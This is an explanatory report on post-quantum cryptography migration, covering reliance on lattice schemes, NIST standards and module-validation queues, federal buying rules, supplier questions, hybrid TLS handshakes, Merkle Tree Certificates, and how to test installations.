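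Keyfactor adds that research by Google and others in 2026 has made it more likely that a quantum computer will break the old algorithms, because the machine needed appears much smaller than people had thought. Keyfactor sells tools for managing certificates and keys, so it benefits from urgency, but the trend in this research supports leaving RSA sooner.

It helps to compare what would happen to recorded traffic under different discoveries. In this table, the hybrid combines P-256 with ML-KEM and both parts work as intended:

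| What an attacker has | P-256 alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantum computer that can run Shor's algorithm | Readable | Safe | Safe |
| A practical attack on P-256 with ordinary computers | Readable | Safe | Safe |
| A practical attack on ML-KEM with ordinary computers | Safe | Readable | Safe |
| A practical quantum attack on ML-KEM, and a machine to run it | Readable | Readable | Readable |

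The hybrid does at least as well as P-256 in every row. An organization that still uses P-256 because it distrusts lattices gains no secrecy by waiting to adopt the hybrid, though it may save some money and avoid a rushed installation. ML-KEM alone does worse only in the third row, and neither Anthropic nor the review group reported an attack of that kind.

The argument is less complete for signatures. An organization that replaces P-384 with ML-DSA alone would be worse off if someone found a practical classical attack on lattices, at least until it heard of the attack and replaced its keys.

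On 1 December, Ryan advised people already using ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA to "do nothing", because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is a greater danger than the new attack. This is good advice for systems that have left RSA. Although it seems to contradict the agencies, it gives no reason to stay on RSA. Ryan told people still planning to deploy these algorithms to watch for guidance from standards bodies. Two days later, NIST said that it remained confident in its standards.

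### The risk of depending on one mathematical family

A better objection to haste is that it could leave almost everyone dependent on lattices. ML-KEM, the only post-quantum standard NIST has published for general key establishment, uses them, as do all the other schemes selected in NIST's original competition except SLH-DSA. Once ML-KEM is in most browsers, VPNs and chips, the discovery of a single weakness in lattice-based cryptography could expose them all, and people who had just paid for one migration would need to pay for another.

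Current public-key cryptography is no more diverse, since Shor's algorithm breaks both RSA and elliptic curves. Moving to ML-KEM is an improvement because it replaces algorithms that have a known and fairly efficient quantum attack with one that has no practical attack. However, systems that all depend on ML-KEM could still fail together.

The usual hybrid does little about it, because a quantum computer breaks the elliptic curve too, leaving only ML-KEM as protection (last row of the table above). Ivezic argues that lasting protection requires two post-quantum algorithms from different families. The VPN company Mullvad has combined Classic McEliece with ML-KEM by default in its desktop software since January 2025. Even after the summer's attacks, an eavesdropper has to break both algorithms, provided the software combines them correctly.

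European authorities offer another way to spread the risk. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC*, a comparison of national recommendations, lists both ML-KEM and FrodoKEM for the EU, with a hybrid required. For the United States, it lists only ML-KEM and no hybrid requirement. FrodoKEM uses unstructured lattices, so Anthropic's attack does not apply to it. However, it is less efficient than ML-KEM, and a general breakthrough against lattices could defeat both. Ivezic also placed FrodoKEM closest, of the main options for key establishment, to what Simon's claim in August would have broken had it been correct.

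How much haste matters depends on what an organization installs. A web server can change algorithms through a software update, so an organization that adopts ML-KEM there can soon replace it if necessary. But if a chip can verify only ML-DSA signatures, its owner is committed to ML-DSA for the life of the device, and a manufacturer in a hurry could produce many such chips. The objection is strongest for these chips, but manufacturers can already use SLH-DSA for signatures instead.

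Even with replaceable software, a later switch cannot protect messages that have already been recorded, as Keyfactor points out. The appointment-software company's patient records, which must stay secret for 25 years, will depend on lattices for much of that time if the company uses ML-KEM alone. But waiting for a standard from a second mathematical family would leave new records relying on RSA, which is weaker. It makes more sense to move now and add another layer when a suitable standard is ready. Ivezic suggests recording the mathematical family behind each key-establishment method in the inventory, which would let the company find within minutes everything that depends on lattices.

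### The review group's advice

CIRG advises organizations to continue the transition, choose the highest security level that each application can support, and design systems in which individual schemes can be replaced quickly. It also encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. It addresses other recommendations to standards bodies and AI companies.

The advice on security levels goes further than NIST's default of ML-KEM-768. It strengthens the case for ML-KEM-1024 in VPNs, archives and other places where an organization controls both ends of the connection. ML-KEM-1024 has more blocks, and Anthropic's attack works poorly when there are more blocks.

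The group strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies standardize more public-key systems of diverse designs, even if these are less efficient. It also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack, what methods the companies tried and how much effort they spent, so that failed attacks are more useful as evidence. An afternoon's failed search is very weak evidence that a system is secure, but a long, well-documented one by a capable model might justify more confidence than many published papers.

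NIST's confidence is compatible with this advice, because a standard can be secure against every known attack and still be a poor choice as the only one available.

### HQC, FN-DSA and the remaining candidates

NIST's list of publications from August 2026 includes no standard for either HQC or FN-DSA, and Fernandez described both as still in preparation at the end of October. These are the schemes that could follow the first three standards:

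| Scheme | Purpose | Mathematics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HQC | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes | NIST selected it in March 2025 and is preparing FIPS 207 |
| FN-DSA, formerly Falcon | Signatures | Structured lattices | NIST is preparing FIPS 206 |
| UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA | Signatures | Quadratic equations with a hidden shortcut | Third-round candidates |
| MQOM | Signatures | Quadratic equations without a hidden shortcut | Third-round candidate |
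| SDitH | Signatures | Error-correcting codes | Third-round candidate |
| FAEST | Signatures | The AES cipher | Third-round candidate |
| SQIsign | Signatures | Maps between elliptic curves, called isogenies | Third-round candidate |
| HAWK | Signatures | Structured lattices | Withdrawn in July 2026 |

HQC matters most for diversity because it is the only key-establishment scheme in the table. Unlike Classic McEliece, it decodes with a public code instead of a disguised one, and the BSI has stated that the McEliece attacks do not affect HQC. But HQC arranges its data in a repeating pattern to save space, much as ML-KEM does. Fernandez compares this pattern to the structure of ideal lattices and thinks it deserves monitoring. Ivezic expected no published HQC standard before 2027, so organizations cannot yet rely on HQC to meet a NIST requirement.

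FN-DSA will add another signature option but little diversity, because it uses the same kind of ring as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, with *n* equal to 512 or 1,024. Ryan lists it among the algorithms whose strength cryptographers should reassess after Anthropic's results.

HAWK was the last lattice scheme in the competition for additional signatures, so the eight remaining candidates all use other mathematics, which carries its own risks. In July, a faster algorithm for isogeny problems reduced SQIsign's estimated security margin, according to Keyfactor. In 2022, an attack that took an average of 53 hours on a laptop broke Rainbow, a relative of UOV that had reached the final round of NIST's original competition.

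## Buying products and checking their validation

Few organizations will program ML-KEM or ML-DSA themselves. The appointment-software company can choose ML-KEM-1024 for its staff VPN, but it can't use the algorithm until the maker of the VPN appliance releases firmware that includes it. A buyer therefore needs to know which products should already have the new algorithms and how to check a supplier's claims. Federal agencies are further limited to cryptographic components that the government has validated, and few of those include post-quantum algorithms yet.

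### Where to expect the new algorithms

In January 2026, CISA published two lists of product categories, drawn up in consultation with the NSA. The first covers categories in which post-quantum products are widely available: cloud platforms, web browsers and servers, messaging software and disk encryption. The second covers categories still in transition. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, these include networking equipment, email, operating systems, identity systems and most security software.

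CISA wants organizations to buy only PQC-capable products in categories where they are widely available. The Quantum Insider's *CISA Issues Federal Buying Guidance for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) explains that products can qualify as capable through key establishment, even though most still use the old signatures. A browser may therefore count as capable while still relying on P-256 or RSA to check a website's identity.

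OMB tells agencies to consult CISA's lists of product categories and to include PQC in their requirements for products in those categories. It is stricter about door and badge systems, which agencies must choose from an approved products list kept by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA is still testing post-quantum access systems with volunteers, so buyers should ask which algorithms a product uses even if it is on the list.

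For cloud services, OMB wants each agency to agree with its FedRAMP-authorized providers on who will do which part of the migration. A provider might add ML-KEM to its key service, for example, while the agency creates new keys and re-encrypts its old files. CISA and the Defense Department, working with GSA, will lead the migration of services that more than one agency uses. An agency that is a service's only federal customer will probably have to do more of the follow-up with the provider itself.

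### Testing an algorithm and validating a module

NIST's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP) checks that a product implements an algorithm correctly. An accredited laboratory tells NIST's test server what the product can do, such as generate keys for ML-KEM-768. The server supplies test vectors, which are fixed inputs with known correct outputs. The laboratory runs the product on these inputs and returns the results to be compared with the correct outputs.

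Key generation normally uses random numbers, so the test has to supply those too. In the toy version of ML-KEM described earlier, the server would supply the secret numbers (3 and 2), the errors (+1 and −1) and the coefficients of both equations. A correct product would then publish 12 and 47.

Developers can practise on a free demonstration server, but NIST issues algorithm certificates only for tests on its production server, which only accredited laboratories can use. A supplier that says it has "passed NIST's test vectors" may have used the demonstration server and have no certificate.

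A product could pass every test of its arithmetic and still be insecure if it chose predictable secrets in normal use or left a private key where other software could read it. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, therefore examines the whole component that performs the cryptography. This component, called a module, may be a software library, a chip or a hardware security module. The CMVP tests modules against FIPS 140-3, which sets requirements for generating random numbers, controlling access to keys, erasing keys and running self-tests. The standard also requires some hardware to have protection against tampering.

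NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages:

1. The supplier hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module.
2. The laboratory sends the evidence to CMVP with a signed recommendation. NIST charges a fee for some types of submission.
3. CMVP staff make a first check, and the laboratory corrects any problems they find.
4. The module waits until its reviewers are free.
5. The reviewers examine the documents and send the laboratory their comments.
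6. The laboratory and supplier respond, sometimes after more testing, and the reviewers may comment again.
7. After a final review, CMVP assigns a certificate number and publishes the entry.

### How a product can support ML-KEM without a validated module

A product can spend months between the two certificates, as SafeLogic's OpenSSL-compatible module did. Archer (2026) reported in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the module's algorithms had certificate A8228 and that the laboratory had submitted the module on 19 May 2026. Six months later, the module was still in the comment stage. Throughout that time, SafeLogic could truthfully advertise NIST-tested ML-KEM, but customers that needed a validated module could not yet rely on this one.

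OpenSSL, a library used in many servers and appliances, took longer overall. Its developers released version 3.5, with ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in April 2025. The module went to CMVP that October, according to CIQ's *PQC on Linux* (2026). It received certificate 5586 in November 2026, about 13 months after going to CMVP and 19 months after the release. CIQ, which sells its own version of Linux, had warned that the review alone often took two years or more.

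Even then, a customer may have to wait for another supplier. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) describes a product whose manufacturer has built OpenSSL into the program. Updating OpenSSL on the server does not change that product. The customer needs the manufacturer to release a new version that contains the validated module and uses it for the right operation.

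A supplier can also have a valid certificate that doesn't cover ML-KEM. Its VPN might use a validated module for AES and P-256 but run ML-KEM in separate, unvalidated code. The supplier could then truthfully say that the VPN "supports ML-KEM" and "contains a FIPS-validated module", and a buyer could easily assume that the validation included ML-KEM.

### How to look up a certificate

The form of the certificate number is a quick first check. Algorithm certificate numbers start with a letter, as in A8228, while module certificate numbers have only digits, as in 5586. A supplier that offers just an "A" number has shown only that its arithmetic is correct.

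With a module number, a buyer can find the entry through NIST's *Validated Modules*, a public search page, and check five things:

1. The certificate is active and was issued under FIPS 140-3. Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, explains that certificates under the previous standard became "historical" on 21 September 2026. An agency may decide to keep such a module in an existing system, but should not choose it for a new one.
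2. The module's name and version match those in the product. OpenSSL lists version 3.5.9 under certificate 5586, so a product with version 3.5.0 needs an explanation.
3. The approved algorithms include ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The module's security policy, a document linked from the entry, gives the sizes and operations.
4. The laboratory tested the module on the operating system and type of processor that the product uses, or the supplier can explain why the validation still applies.
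5. The product uses the module for the job in question, with its approved mode switched on.

The last point is not in NIST's database, so the supplier has to confirm it in writing. For a general search, NIST recommends cmvpcerts.net in its FAQ. The site counts the validated modules that implement each post-quantum standard.

### The queue in late 2026

Hurst found ML-KEM or ML-DSA in only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records by December 2026, 17 for software and 6 for hardware security modules. In March, Regenscheid (2026) had already counted 91 tested implementations of ML-KEM, 81 of ML-DSA and 33 of SLH-DSA in *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines*. The figures are not directly comparable because one module can contain several implementations, but tested implementations are clearly much more common than validated modules.

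On 24 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 182 entries, of which it displayed 174:

| Stage | Modules | Who has to act next |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review or under review | 84 | CMVP |
| Responses to comments | 20 | CMVP |
| Corrections or comments to answer | 65 | Laboratory and supplier |
| Payment or final review | 5 | NIST, CMVP or the laboratory |

More than a third of the displayed modules were waiting for a laboratory or supplier to act. If a supplier blames NIST for a delay, a buyer can check that claim against the module's stage and the date it got there. Listing is voluntary, so a supplier may have submitted a module that doesn't appear. Most entries also don't indicate whether the module contains post-quantum algorithms.

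Most modules now wait only a short time for a reviewer. Of the 12 still waiting, eight had joined the queue within the previous four weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025. No module had been under review for as long as four months, so exchanging comments probably takes up much of the total time.

The best official figure for that total is from early 2026. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that the last 30 validations had taken 348 days on average. David Hawes, who manages the program at NIST, said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. He said his team did this "in spite of" losing staff, and would have cut the backlog further if those staff had stayed.

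NIST had lost more than 700 positions since the start of 2025. About 89 of them were in its Information Technology Laboratory, which had 289 people left. The laboratory does much more than validation, so these figures don't show how many reviewers CMVP lost. The losses still make it risky to assume that the queue will keep shrinking as more post-quantum modules arrive.

A supplier's submission date therefore matters as much as its release date. Agencies must have post-quantum key establishment on their priority systems by the end of 2030. If a module takes 348 days from submission to certificate, a supplier would have to submit it by mid-January 2030 to have the certificate by then. That would leave no time to put the module into a product or for agencies to install it. An agency would be wise to ask for submission by the end of 2028.

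### What an agency can do while it waits

An agency may break the validation rule if it switches on unvalidated ML-KEM, but waiting leaves more traffic for attackers to record. In its memorandum, OMB does not mention the validation queue or say which duty comes first. The agency can at least start with systems for which one of the 23 validated modules is suitable, and require other suppliers to deliver a validated version by a fixed date.

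A hybrid may help with the rest. NIST's guidance on deriving keys, SP 800-56C, allows a product to combine a secret from an approved method with one from another method. A validated module could handle P-256 while the ML-KEM code is still awaiting validation. The agency would then comply because of P-256 but rely on unvalidated code for protection against a quantum computer, so it should get its security officials to approve the arrangement first.

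Cloud providers have somewhat more freedom. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), a provider may, should or must use validated modules to protect federal customers' data, depending on the service's certification class. Every provider must document its modules and their validation status. From 1 January 2027, the rules apply to services with existing certifications, with a grace period.

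FedRAMP also accepts "update streams" of validated modules. An earlier FedRAMP policy defined an update stream as the latest patches and updates, whatever their validation status. Without this allowance, a provider might have to leave a known vulnerability unpatched because the fixed version was still waiting for a certificate.

FedRAMP explained in a note added on 5 October 2026 that the allowance does not cover algorithms introduced by an update, because they have never been validated. A provider can patch its old module, but it cannot treat ML-KEM as validated if the patch added it. In the strictest class, ML-KEM needs its own certificate before the provider can rely on it for compliance.

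NIST's long-term plan for shortening the queue is automation. Reviewers have had to read hundreds of pages of documents for a module, some in PDF files they could not search. In April, NIST (2026) published a draft, SP 1800-40, on having laboratories submit test evidence in a standard machine-readable format. A demonstration server was already running by then, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*. NIST ultimately wants validation to take days, but Hawes suggested that this could be difficult with his current staff, so buyers should not count on it for 2027 purchases.

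### Products for national security systems

Suppliers to the military and intelligence agencies often need another approval as well. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs, has laboratories evaluate commercial products such as firewalls and operating systems, and publishes a list of those that pass. In August 2026, its Policy Letter 33 set dates for turning away products that do not follow the NSA's algorithm lists. atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, an account by a testing laboratory, gives these dates:

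| Date | NIAP's rule |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Accepts no new product for evaluation unless it meets at least CNSA 1.0 |
| 1 July 2027 | Stops adding products that do not meet CNSA 1.0 to its list |
| 1 January 2028 | Accepts no new product unless all its cryptography meets CNSA 2.0 |
| 1 January 2029 | Stops adding products that do not meet CNSA 2.0 |

NIAP will prioritize products that fully comply with CNSA 2.0, then those that partly comply. It will also archive listed products that do not comply, but it has not yet set the dates.

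CNSA 1.0 contains no post-quantum public-key algorithms. NIAP could therefore list a firewall with only RSA and P-384 in 2028, a year after new national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms. A military buyer has to check for CNSA 2.0 separately. If the radio manufacturer's product needs this evaluation, the company has a strong reason to skip CNSA 1.0, because a product that meets only that version would go to the back of the queue and might soon be archived.

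### What to ask a supplier

NIST's FAQ links to a list of 31 questions that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, published in July with CISA and the NSA as partners. The list includes a short description of a good answer to each question. A sales team can't easily improvise answers to some of them, such as which components need new hardware, whether the boot process can accept post-quantum signatures, and whether customers must pay extra for PQC.

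The Australian Signals Directorate accepts hybrids only as a temporary measure and wants suppliers to have a plan for removing the old algorithm. A buyer that prefers to keep a hybrid, for the reasons given earlier, should change the question about that plan before sending it. The list also includes a request for evidence that the supplier's cryptographic libraries have been validated or independently examined, but not for a certificate number, which US agencies and their contractors should add.

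AUSCERT's *Vendor Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), from an Australian cyber emergency response team, scores suppliers' answers. For example, a supplier that answers "yes" to having a board-approved strategy gets two points and must give the name or title of the executive in charge. One that answers "in progress" gets one point and must give an expected date. Scores help a buyer compare dozens of suppliers, but someone still has to read the dates, because a plan due in 2034 might get the same point as one due next spring.

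Suppose the appointment-software company sends five questions to the maker of its VPN appliance. The maker and its answers are invented, but the certificate is OpenSSL's real one:

| Question | Useful answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithms and sizes will you support? | ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 for key establishment. Signatures will stay on RSA for now. | "Quantum-safe, military-grade encryption." |
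| In which release, and when? | Firmware 8.2, on 15 March 2027, for all models sold since 2022. | "PQC is on our roadmap." |
| Which validated module performs ML-KEM? | OpenSSL FIPS Provider 3.5.9, certificate 5586. Firmware 8.2 uses it for VPN key establishment in FIPS mode. | "We are FIPS compliant." |
| How do we switch it on, and what does it cost? | One setting, off by default, described in the manual. No extra fee. | "Your account manager can discuss premium options." |
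| What can't you upgrade? | The start-up code checks firmware with a fixed RSA-3072 key. Changing that needs new hardware. | "Our platform is fully crypto-agile." |

The useful answers contain bad news about the signatures and the start-up code, but the company can plan around both. The evasive answers may all be honest. "Quantum-safe" could refer to AES, and "FIPS compliant" could mean that the maker follows the standard but has never submitted a module for validation. Under the Australian guidance, general assurances and vague dates are concerns to pursue rather than automatic grounds for rejection, since some suppliers don't have the details at first.

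The company is private and has no contract that requires validated cryptography, so it doesn't need to wait for a certificate. If the VPN maker offered ML-KEM from a well-maintained library in March and expected its certificate a year later, the company should install the March release. Waiting would leave another year of patient records protected only by P-256.

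## Installing and testing the new algorithms

The appointment-software company's website is the easiest of its systems to change, because an ordinary software update supplies ML-KEM. The server runs nginx with OpenSSL 3.0, which has no post-quantum algorithms. The IT manager installs a build of nginx that uses OpenSSL 3.5 or later and adds one line to the configuration:

`ssl_ecdh_curve X25519MLKEM768:X25519;`

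The first name stands for a hybrid of ML-KEM-768 and X25519, the key exchange that uses Curve25519. The second keeps plain X25519 available for visitors with older software. NIST's FAQ links to a list of the Linux versions on which nginx can do this.

### The hybrid handshake, message by message

Engineers call the opening exchange of a TLS connection the handshake. OMB describes the hybrid version for TLS 1.3, and with this pair of algorithms it works as follows:

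1. In the ClientHello, the browser sends the site's name, a list of the algorithms it supports and its "key share", the public keys for this connection. With X25519 alone, the key share is 32 bytes. The hybrid adds a 1,184-byte ML-KEM key, which makes 1,216 bytes.
2. In the ServerHello, the server announces that it has chosen the hybrid. It uses the browser's ML-KEM key to encapsulate a fresh secret, and replies with the 1,088-byte ciphertext and its own 32-byte X25519 key. Its key share grows from 32 bytes to 1,120.
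3. Both sides now hold a 32-byte secret from ML-KEM and another from X25519. Each joins the two end to end, with the ML-KEM secret first, and feeds the 64 bytes into the function that TLS 1.3 uses to make session keys. The function also takes in a hash of the messages so far.
4. The server sends its certificates, already encrypted, and signs a hash of the handshake with its private key. The hybrid changes nothing here.
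5. Each side sends a "Finished" message, a keyed hash of the whole exchange. If anyone altered a message on the way, the hashes differ and the connection ends.

Browsers usually send a separate X25519 key as well, so that a server without ML-KEM can answer at once.

### Delay, failures and use

The hybrid adds 2,272 bytes in total but no extra round trip. Those bytes take less than 2 milliseconds to send on a 10-megabit connection, but more than a third of a second on a 50-kilobit link to a remote sensor, which could matter if the sensor reconnects every minute.

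A poor choice of settings can delay a connection more than the extra bytes do. If a server accepts only a method for which the browser sent no key, it has to request a second ClientHello, and the visitor waits for another round trip. A public website that required ML-KEM-1024 would often cause this delay, and browsers that don't support that size would be unable to connect.

The hybrid is already common on the web. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73 percent of human connections to Cloudflare's network use post-quantum key establishment. TecStudio's *Firefox acelera criptografia mais forte após alerta da NSA* (2026) puts the share of Firefox connections at 52 percent. The two figures measure different things, because Cloudflare counts visitors with any browser who reach its own up-to-date servers, while Firefox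 connects to servers of every age. Old browsers also lower the figures. Firefox has supported ML-KEM since version 132 on desktop but only since version 145 on Android, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

Browser makers could hardly have left the hybrid switched on for so many people if it often broke connections. But this is indirect evidence, and weak evidence of how one company's old firewall will handle the hybrid. The IT manager can get better evidence by recording the median handshake time and the number of failed handshakes for a week before and a week after the change, ideally on one server out of several.

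### Why certificates are harder

Connections that use ML-KEM still rely on RSA or elliptic curves to prove the site's identity. An attacker who could forge a bank's signature while the connection was opening could pose as the bank to the browser and as a customer to the bank. The attacker could then run a separate ML-KEM exchange with each and read everything they sent each other.

Replacing the signatures is harder mainly because of their number. Besides the two keys and three signatures counted earlier, a typical site sends signed receipts from two public logs, in which authorities record the certificates they issue so that outsiders can spot a false one. Counting only keys and signatures, the handshake grows as follows, where the intermediate authority is the one that issued the site's certificate:

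| Item | P-256, bytes | ML-DSA-44, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Site's public key | 64 | 1,312 |
| Intermediate authority's public key | 64 | 1,312 |
| Root's signature on the intermediate certificate | 64 | 2,420 |
| Intermediate's signature on the site's certificate | 64 | 2,420 |
| Two log receipts | 128 | 4,840 |
| Site's signature on the handshake | 64 | 2,420 |
| Total | 448 | 14,724 |

Real handshakes today carry about 1,248 bytes of this data, according to a summary on quantum.security, presumably because many chains still contain longer RSA keys and signatures. ML-DSA-44 would multiply even that total by almost 12.

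The size matters because a server usually starts by sending about ten packets, or roughly 14,600 bytes, and waits for an acknowledgement before sending more. The 14,724 bytes exceed that limit even without domain names or expiry dates. On a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip, the visitor would wait another 100 milliseconds for the page.

In *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte*, Cao (2026) measured how longer certificate chains delay the first byte from sites behind content delivery networks, which keep copies of pages close to visitors. The delay rose in steps, each time the chain outgrew what the server could send in one go. Cao also padded elliptic-curve chains to about the length of the ML-DSA ones, to separate the effect of size from that of the algorithm. Returning visitors face less delay because their browsers can often resume an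 earlier session.

Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reported that handshakes of more than 10 kilobytes would break roughly 5 percent of connections on real networks. An online shop would not accept losing that many visitors to prevent a forgery that may still be years away.

The size of ordinary ML-DSA certificates matters less on a company's internal network. Two ML-DSA-65 keys and three signatures total 13,831 bytes, which users won't notice at the start of a VPN session that lasts all day.

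### Merkle Tree Certificates

For public websites, browser makers and certification authorities have settled on a different format, the Merkle Tree Certificate (MTC). An authority signs once for a large batch of certificates, and each site sends a short proof that its own certificate belongs to the batch. GeekRadar's description of Cloudflare's design, slightly simplified, has these steps:

1. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, then adds a record with the domain's name and public key to a log.
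2. It hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains at the top.
3. The authority and another trusted party sign a checkpoint that fixes the top hash.
4. Browsers download signed checkpoints in the background and reuse them for many sites.
5. When someone visits, the site sends its record and the few hashes that the browser needs to recalculate the top one.

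In a log with eight records, A to H, the site can prove that C is among them by sending the hash of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E to H. The browser hashes C and combines the result with the hash of D, then with the joint hash of A and B, and then with the joint hash of E to H. The final result must equal the top hash that the browser already has. A forger who replaced the public key in C would change every hash from C to the top.

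Doubling the number of records in a Merkle Tree Certificate (MTC) log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 8.4 million records, the proof is 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 736 bytes. The site must still send its public key and sign the handshake, so with ML-DSA-44 the total is 4,468 bytes, less than a third of the 14,724 bytes for an ordinary chain. Cao found that MTCs let chains grow two to three times larger before the extra delay appeared, compared with about 1.6 times for the delivery networks' own ways of saving space.

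The saving depends on the browser having a recent checkpoint. A newly installed browser may not have one, and the site then has to send a standalone version that includes the signatures. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple's rules require signatures from three parties. If all three used ML-DSA-44, the standalone version would bring the total to 11,728 bytes, back in the range where Tech Times expects failures.

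Apple also limits these certificates to seven days, so a company that still installs certificates by hand once a year should automate its renewals before MTCs arrive.

### What the browser makers plan

Google does not intend to support both formats on the public web. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the Chrome team as having "no immediate plan" to accept post-quantum certificates in today's format, X.509, from public authorities. In February, Google (2026) said it expected to support these certificates later in the year, but only for private use, such as on a company's internal network. A supplier that sells a "post-quantum certificate" for a public website should therefore explain which browsers will accept it.

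Chrome will keep a separate list of authorities that may issue MTCs. NIST's FAQ includes the first version of the rules for that list, dated 4 December 2026. Google also plans to let a site declare that it uses only quantum-resistant certificates. Without such a declaration, an attacker could forge a certificate of the old kind, and the browser would still accept it.

Mozilla announced on 3 December that it was moving Firefox away from certificates that use P-256 and replacing parts of the browser that depend on the curve. It gave no dates and said it had no inside information about the AI discoveries, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), a Reuters report. NIST also lists Mozilla and Apple among the organizations that aim to use MTCs.

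Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. GeekRadar reports that the company aims to be ready to issue Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) by the end of March, though it still needs approval from Chrome's program. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, chose the same format in June.

Sites that depend on a P-256 authority cannot wait for MTCs, because Chrome's deadline is 15 March. They need an ordinary replacement certificate first. To check a site, an administrator can run:

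`openssl s_client -connect example.com:443 -showcerts`

The program numbers the certificates it receives. Number 0 is the site's own, and the rest belong to certificate authorities. A P-256 key at number 1 or above means the site needs a replacement. A root that the server doesn't send needs a separate check.

Google has set no deadline for replacing the site's own key. More than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to Reuters. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) notes that Let's Encrypt's elliptic-curve authorities already use 384-bit keys. The appointment-software company can also replace its server's key when it renews its certificate in February.

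### How installations fail

Four kinds of failure account for much of the trouble to expect:

| Failure | What people notice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The connection silently falls back to an old algorithm | Nothing | Offer only the hybrid and see whether the connection succeeds |
| A network device drops the larger message | Timeouts or resets, often at only one site | Connect from that site with the hybrid, then with X25519 alone |
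| Hardware cannot hold or use the new key | Errors when staff create, import or back up a key | Take a key through its whole life on a spare device |
| A client cannot verify the new signature | Certificate errors, or a device that stops accepting updates | Present a test certificate and a test update to every type of client |

Silent fallback is the hardest to notice because the page loads normally. It happened on the nginx server described earlier, where the software took its settings from the default site. With OpenSSL 3.5 or later, the IT manager can force the issue:

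`openssl s_client -connect example.com:443 -groups X25519MLKEM768`

The program now offers no alternative, so a server without the hybrid has to refuse the connection. If several servers share the website's traffic, each one needs to be tested. A successful connection proves only that the server can use ML-KEM, so the manager should also log which method real visitors' connections use. NIST's FAQ links to a Cloudflare page that checks whether a browser offers post-quantum encryption.

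Version 10.1 of OpenSSH, the usual program for SSH connections, automatically warns administrators when their connection to a remote machine is not safe against quantum computers. NIST explains that the warning appears when the server did not offer either of two post-quantum methods, `mlkem768x25519-sha256` and `sntrup761x25519-sha512`. Updating the server normally fixes this. A federal agency can conclude less from the absence of a warning, because `sntrup761x25519-sha512` uses an algorithm that NIST has not standardized. Administrators can run `ssh -v` to see which method is in use. The warning covers only key establishment, so a connection without it may still rely on an old signature.

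The 1,216-byte key share can cause dropped messages. A packet usually has room for about 1,460 bytes of data, and the rest of the ClientHello takes up several hundred, so the message no longer fits in one packet. Some older firewalls and load balancers drop it because they were built to handle a ClientHello only in a single packet. The server's log may contain nothing, since the complete message never arrived. If a connection from the affected office works with X25519 alone but fails with the hybrid, the manager can record the traffic on both sides of each device to find the one responsible. Updating that device is better than switching off ML-KEM for everyone.

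Hardware problems often appear late, after a device has successfully created a key. An ML-DSA-65 private key in its standard form is 126 times as long as a P-256 one, so a security module with room for thousands of old keys may hold far fewer new ones. A proper test involves creating as many keys as the organization expects to use, signing with them at the peak rate, restarting the device, and restoring a backup to a second one. The second device needs the same firmware, or the backup may not work.

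Signature tests have to include invalid signatures, because otherwise a faulty program that accepts everything would pass. A client that accepts a valid ML-DSA signature should reject the same signature with one byte changed, and a client for hybrid signatures should reject a pair in which only one signature is valid. The company can put the test certificate on a separate internal address, so that laptops that cannot read it don't lose access to anything important. To test its update program, the company needs a copy of every version that clinics still run.

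### Design choices that make an algorithm replaceable

The website took one update and one line of configuration because its software was built for such changes. OMB's memorandum recommends four design choices that provide this cryptographic agility, and NIST discusses the difficulties at length in CSWP 39:

| Design choice | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set algorithms in configuration | An administrator edits one line in the nginx file | Anyone who can edit the file can weaken the encryption |
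| Use replaceable libraries | OpenSSL 3 loads algorithms from separate "providers" | More options for programmers to misuse, and new versions to test and validate |
| Negotiate algorithms, and protect the negotiation | TLS 1.3 signs a hash of the handshake | Old algorithms tend to stay on the list for years |
| Let key systems hold several types of key | A security module stores P-384 and ML-DSA keys side by side | Larger or newer hardware, and more keys to manage |

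Protecting the negotiation prevents downgrade attacks. For example, an attacker might delete the hybrid from the browser's list so that the browser appears to support only X25519. In TLS 1.3, the server signs a hash of the shortened list, the browser detects that it doesn't match the list it sent, and the connection fails. NIST warns that this protection must be at least as strong as the algorithms it guards, because an attacker who could forge the server's signature could also hide the change to the list. Until certificates change, an organization that controls both ends of a connection is safer if it removes the old methods from the list, and OMB wants agencies' devices to allow this.

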